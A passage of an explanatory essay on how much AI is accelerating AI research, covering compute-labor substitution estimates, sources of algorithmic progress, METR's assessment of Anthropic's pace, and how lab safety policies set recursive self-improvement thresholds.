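| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 4.3 times |

If AI speeds up only the engineering, the result is much the same for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. The elasticity matters far more if AI speeds up everything the staff do. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double research output.

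A lab can also run short of computing for training the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates this from a shortage of computing for experiments. A lab might find a better method in a week and still need months to train a large model with it.

### Can labor replace computing?

Using their simpler model, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at 2.58. With equal weights on the two, ten times the labor would then raise research output 4.6 times. Their alternative model gave an elasticity of about zero, in which case the extra labor would not raise output at all.

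The two models disagree because they measure computing differently. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for staff. The alternative model counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. If a lab has 1,000 times as much research computing but its largest model takes 1,000 times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu found that the cost of each of these experiments rose even faster than the cost of staff. Labs kept paying for both, which suggests that neither could replace the other.

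Which model is better depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. Meta forecast the performance of the largest version of Llama 3 from tests that used at most 1/3,800 as much computing. When small tests work this well, a lab with limited computing can still try many ideas. But some methods help only at large scale, so small tests can miss their benefits.

The data can't settle the question. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

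The simpler estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the range in which computing limits what extra labor can achieve.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. The September 2026 review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still calls the evidence on computing mixed. Its conclusion is firmer on another possible limit, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It cites estimates that once AI research is fully automated, AI labor would grow fast enough to outpace that difficulty, though it notes that these estimates rest on limited data.

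Even a reliable estimate of the elasticity would not show the effect of automating engineering alone, because Whitfill and Wu's labor figures combine engineers, researchers and all other staff.

### Where does algorithmic progress come from?

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less computing. It has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than three times the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. But he called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

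Algorithmic progress includes a lot of engineering, so this doesn't necessarily show that ideas matter more than engineering. Cleaner data and better reinforcement learning environments count as algorithmic progress because they let a lab reach the same capability with fewer operations. Raising a cluster's utilization doesn't count if progress is measured in operations, because the chips perform the same number of operations in less time.

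An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes were responsible. They removed modern improvements, such as better learning algorithms, one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the changes had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined reduction was smaller than the product of the separate ones.

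Two larger changes had effects that grew with the amount of computing used. One was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text in sequence, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other was to train models on more data relative to their size.

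Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the rebalancing of data and model size a factor of 3.7. Together, these two make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The smaller changes in the analysis contributed a combined factor of only about 2.6.

The extrapolation is very long, since the study's largest test model had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The total also excludes better tokenizers and data selection, because the available estimates were too uncertain, so it misses much of the engineering in data work.

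If the result is right, a few ideas produced most of the progress. But labs could get the full gain from the Transformer only by training much larger models, which required clusters and software that engineers built. Ideas and implementation are also hard to separate in the second change, which corrected a rule that Kaplan and other OpenAI staff had published in 2020. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the test models, a mistake in counting parameters, and a setting for the start of training that was fixed when it should have varied. Careful engineering might have caught some of these problems.

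If AI did all the research but a lab's training compute stopped growing, some new methods would be worth less than the historical record suggests, because their gains depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the figures much.

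### What do the pay offers show?

Pay is another clue to what labs find scarce. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At Anthropic's average cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026, that sum would cover about 78 people for a year. Meta would have had little reason to offer so much to one person if it could have gotten the same results by hiring that many ordinary employees for a year.

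One explanation for Meta's offers is that good research judgment is rare and saves a lab a lot of computing, though good engineering can save just as much. A new hire may also know how a rival trains its models, including the research ideas and the engineering behind them. OpenAI gives researchers and engineers the same title, so even a list of who received offers would not show whether Meta was paying for research or engineering skill.

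The offers also went to very few people. They show what labs will offer the most sought-after staff, but a lab that pays one person $100 million may still be short of ordinary engineers.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving?

METR has made the most direct measurement of whether AI is speeding up a frontier lab. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

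The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR's main estimate is that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

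METR also tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been particularly useful for judging how much computing limits progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better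 AI systems.)

Automation might not be the cause of such a speedup, since progress has sped up this much before without AI doing most of the work. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning and to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method could cause a similar speedup.

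There are also reasons to take the result seriously. Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but the internal models make that view hard to maintain. The result also went against some experts' expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

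### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. Kwa stressed that the estimate was a personal view and that others at METR disagreed with it.

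If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, code output could not have risen eightfold. A researcher who used to spend half their time on code could at most double the number of projects they finish, and therefore the amount of code. People must therefore be using more code per project, whether or not all of it is useful.

Kwa instead used a production function in which code and other work can partly replace each other. In the Cobb-Douglas version, if coding originally took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would multiply research output by

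8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If code is a poor substitute for other work, the amount of code can rise eightfold only when AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs, and people use it to make things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Suppose AI-written code is 1.5 times as long for the same function, and half of it has almost no value. The eightfold increase in code would then be only a 2.7-fold increase in value, and researcher uplift would be only 1.6.

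Estimating the effect on overall progress takes two more steps. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so their output does not translate fully into algorithmic progress. In a model that Greenblatt proposed, and that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses, algorithmic progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labs also improve their models by using more computing power for training, a source of progress that AI coding tools don't directly speed up. The last two rows of the table show the effect on overall progress if better algorithms previously accounted for half or 80 percent of it.

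| Quantity | Eight times the code, at face value | After discounting long and useless code |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Overall progress, if algorithms were half of it | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Overall progress, if algorithms were 80% of it | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |

An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up overall progress by 20 to 60 percent. This fits a statement Kwa quotes from Anthropic, which said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace and that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution, not research judgment.

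These figures are lower than METR's 1.9, perhaps partly because the code figure covers April to June and METR's data run until October. AI may also help with work other than coding, which this calculation leaves out.

### What would a doubling require?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's doubling to the researcher uplift that would explain it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If algorithms account for a share a of overall progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become 1 + 1/a times as fast for overall progress to double. If labor and research compute matter equally and research compute gets no extra boost, researcher uplift must be the square of that number.

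| Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Required speedup in algorithmic progress | Required researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 5.1 times |

Cotra estimates an uplift of about 4 to 9 times, then raises this to perhaps 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. An uplift of 10 means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more than a lab would gain by hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times.

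That self-report is weak evidence. When Anthropic published an earlier staff estimate, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company what it had asked staff and how long they had spent answering.

If engineering is 70 percent of a lab's work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating it to 3.3 times, so faster engineering alone could not produce an uplift this large. A speedup of 5 times would require AI to take over at least 80 percent of the work, and 9 times would require about 89 percent. If AI labor caused the doubling, then either engineering is a larger share of the work than people have guessed, researchers have found more productive ways to use the added engineering capacity, or AI is already helping a great deal with research judgment.

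Extra computing could also explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but experiments use computing too. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the increase in experimental computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

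Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires a researcher uplift of 5.3 if research computing stays on its old path. With twice that much research computing, the required uplift falls to 3.0, which automating the engineering alone could just about provide at the 70 percent lab. Overall progress could therefore double with AI that does nearly all the engineering and little of the research, as long as the lab also buys enough chips.

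Tadepalli's distinction between the effects of AI and of computing is less clear than it looks. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI let its staff run more experiments, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration as well.

### Milestones in forecasts and safety policies

Forecasters often assume that AI will automate engineering before the rest of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has a milestone called the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding for AI research better and faster than the best human coders. The "superhuman AI researcher", which can do all the thinking that AI research requires, comes later. In the scenario, the equivalent of 50,000 of the best coders working at 30 times human speed makes a lab's algorithmic progress only about four times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes this to bottlenecks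 and diminishing returns to coding, the limits that Amdahl's law and the production function describe.

OpenAI made a similar division in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The second condition depends only on the speed of progress, so a model could meet it through any kind of work.

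In 2025, the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The version that took effect in July 2026 bases the threshold on the company's overall pace of progress instead. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the cause could plausibly be AI rather than more computing or other inputs.

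The entry-level test could miss a large acceleration. AI that did all the engineering but could not choose experiments could make the whole lab much faster without being able to replace even a junior researcher. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for failing to account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

A test of overall pace avoids that problem but depends on uncertain estimates. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate of just under double and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),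 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold.

Anthropic's position then changed within weeks. In its filing to sell shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold allows this, but Anthropic has not said that its current models have doubled the pace of its research.
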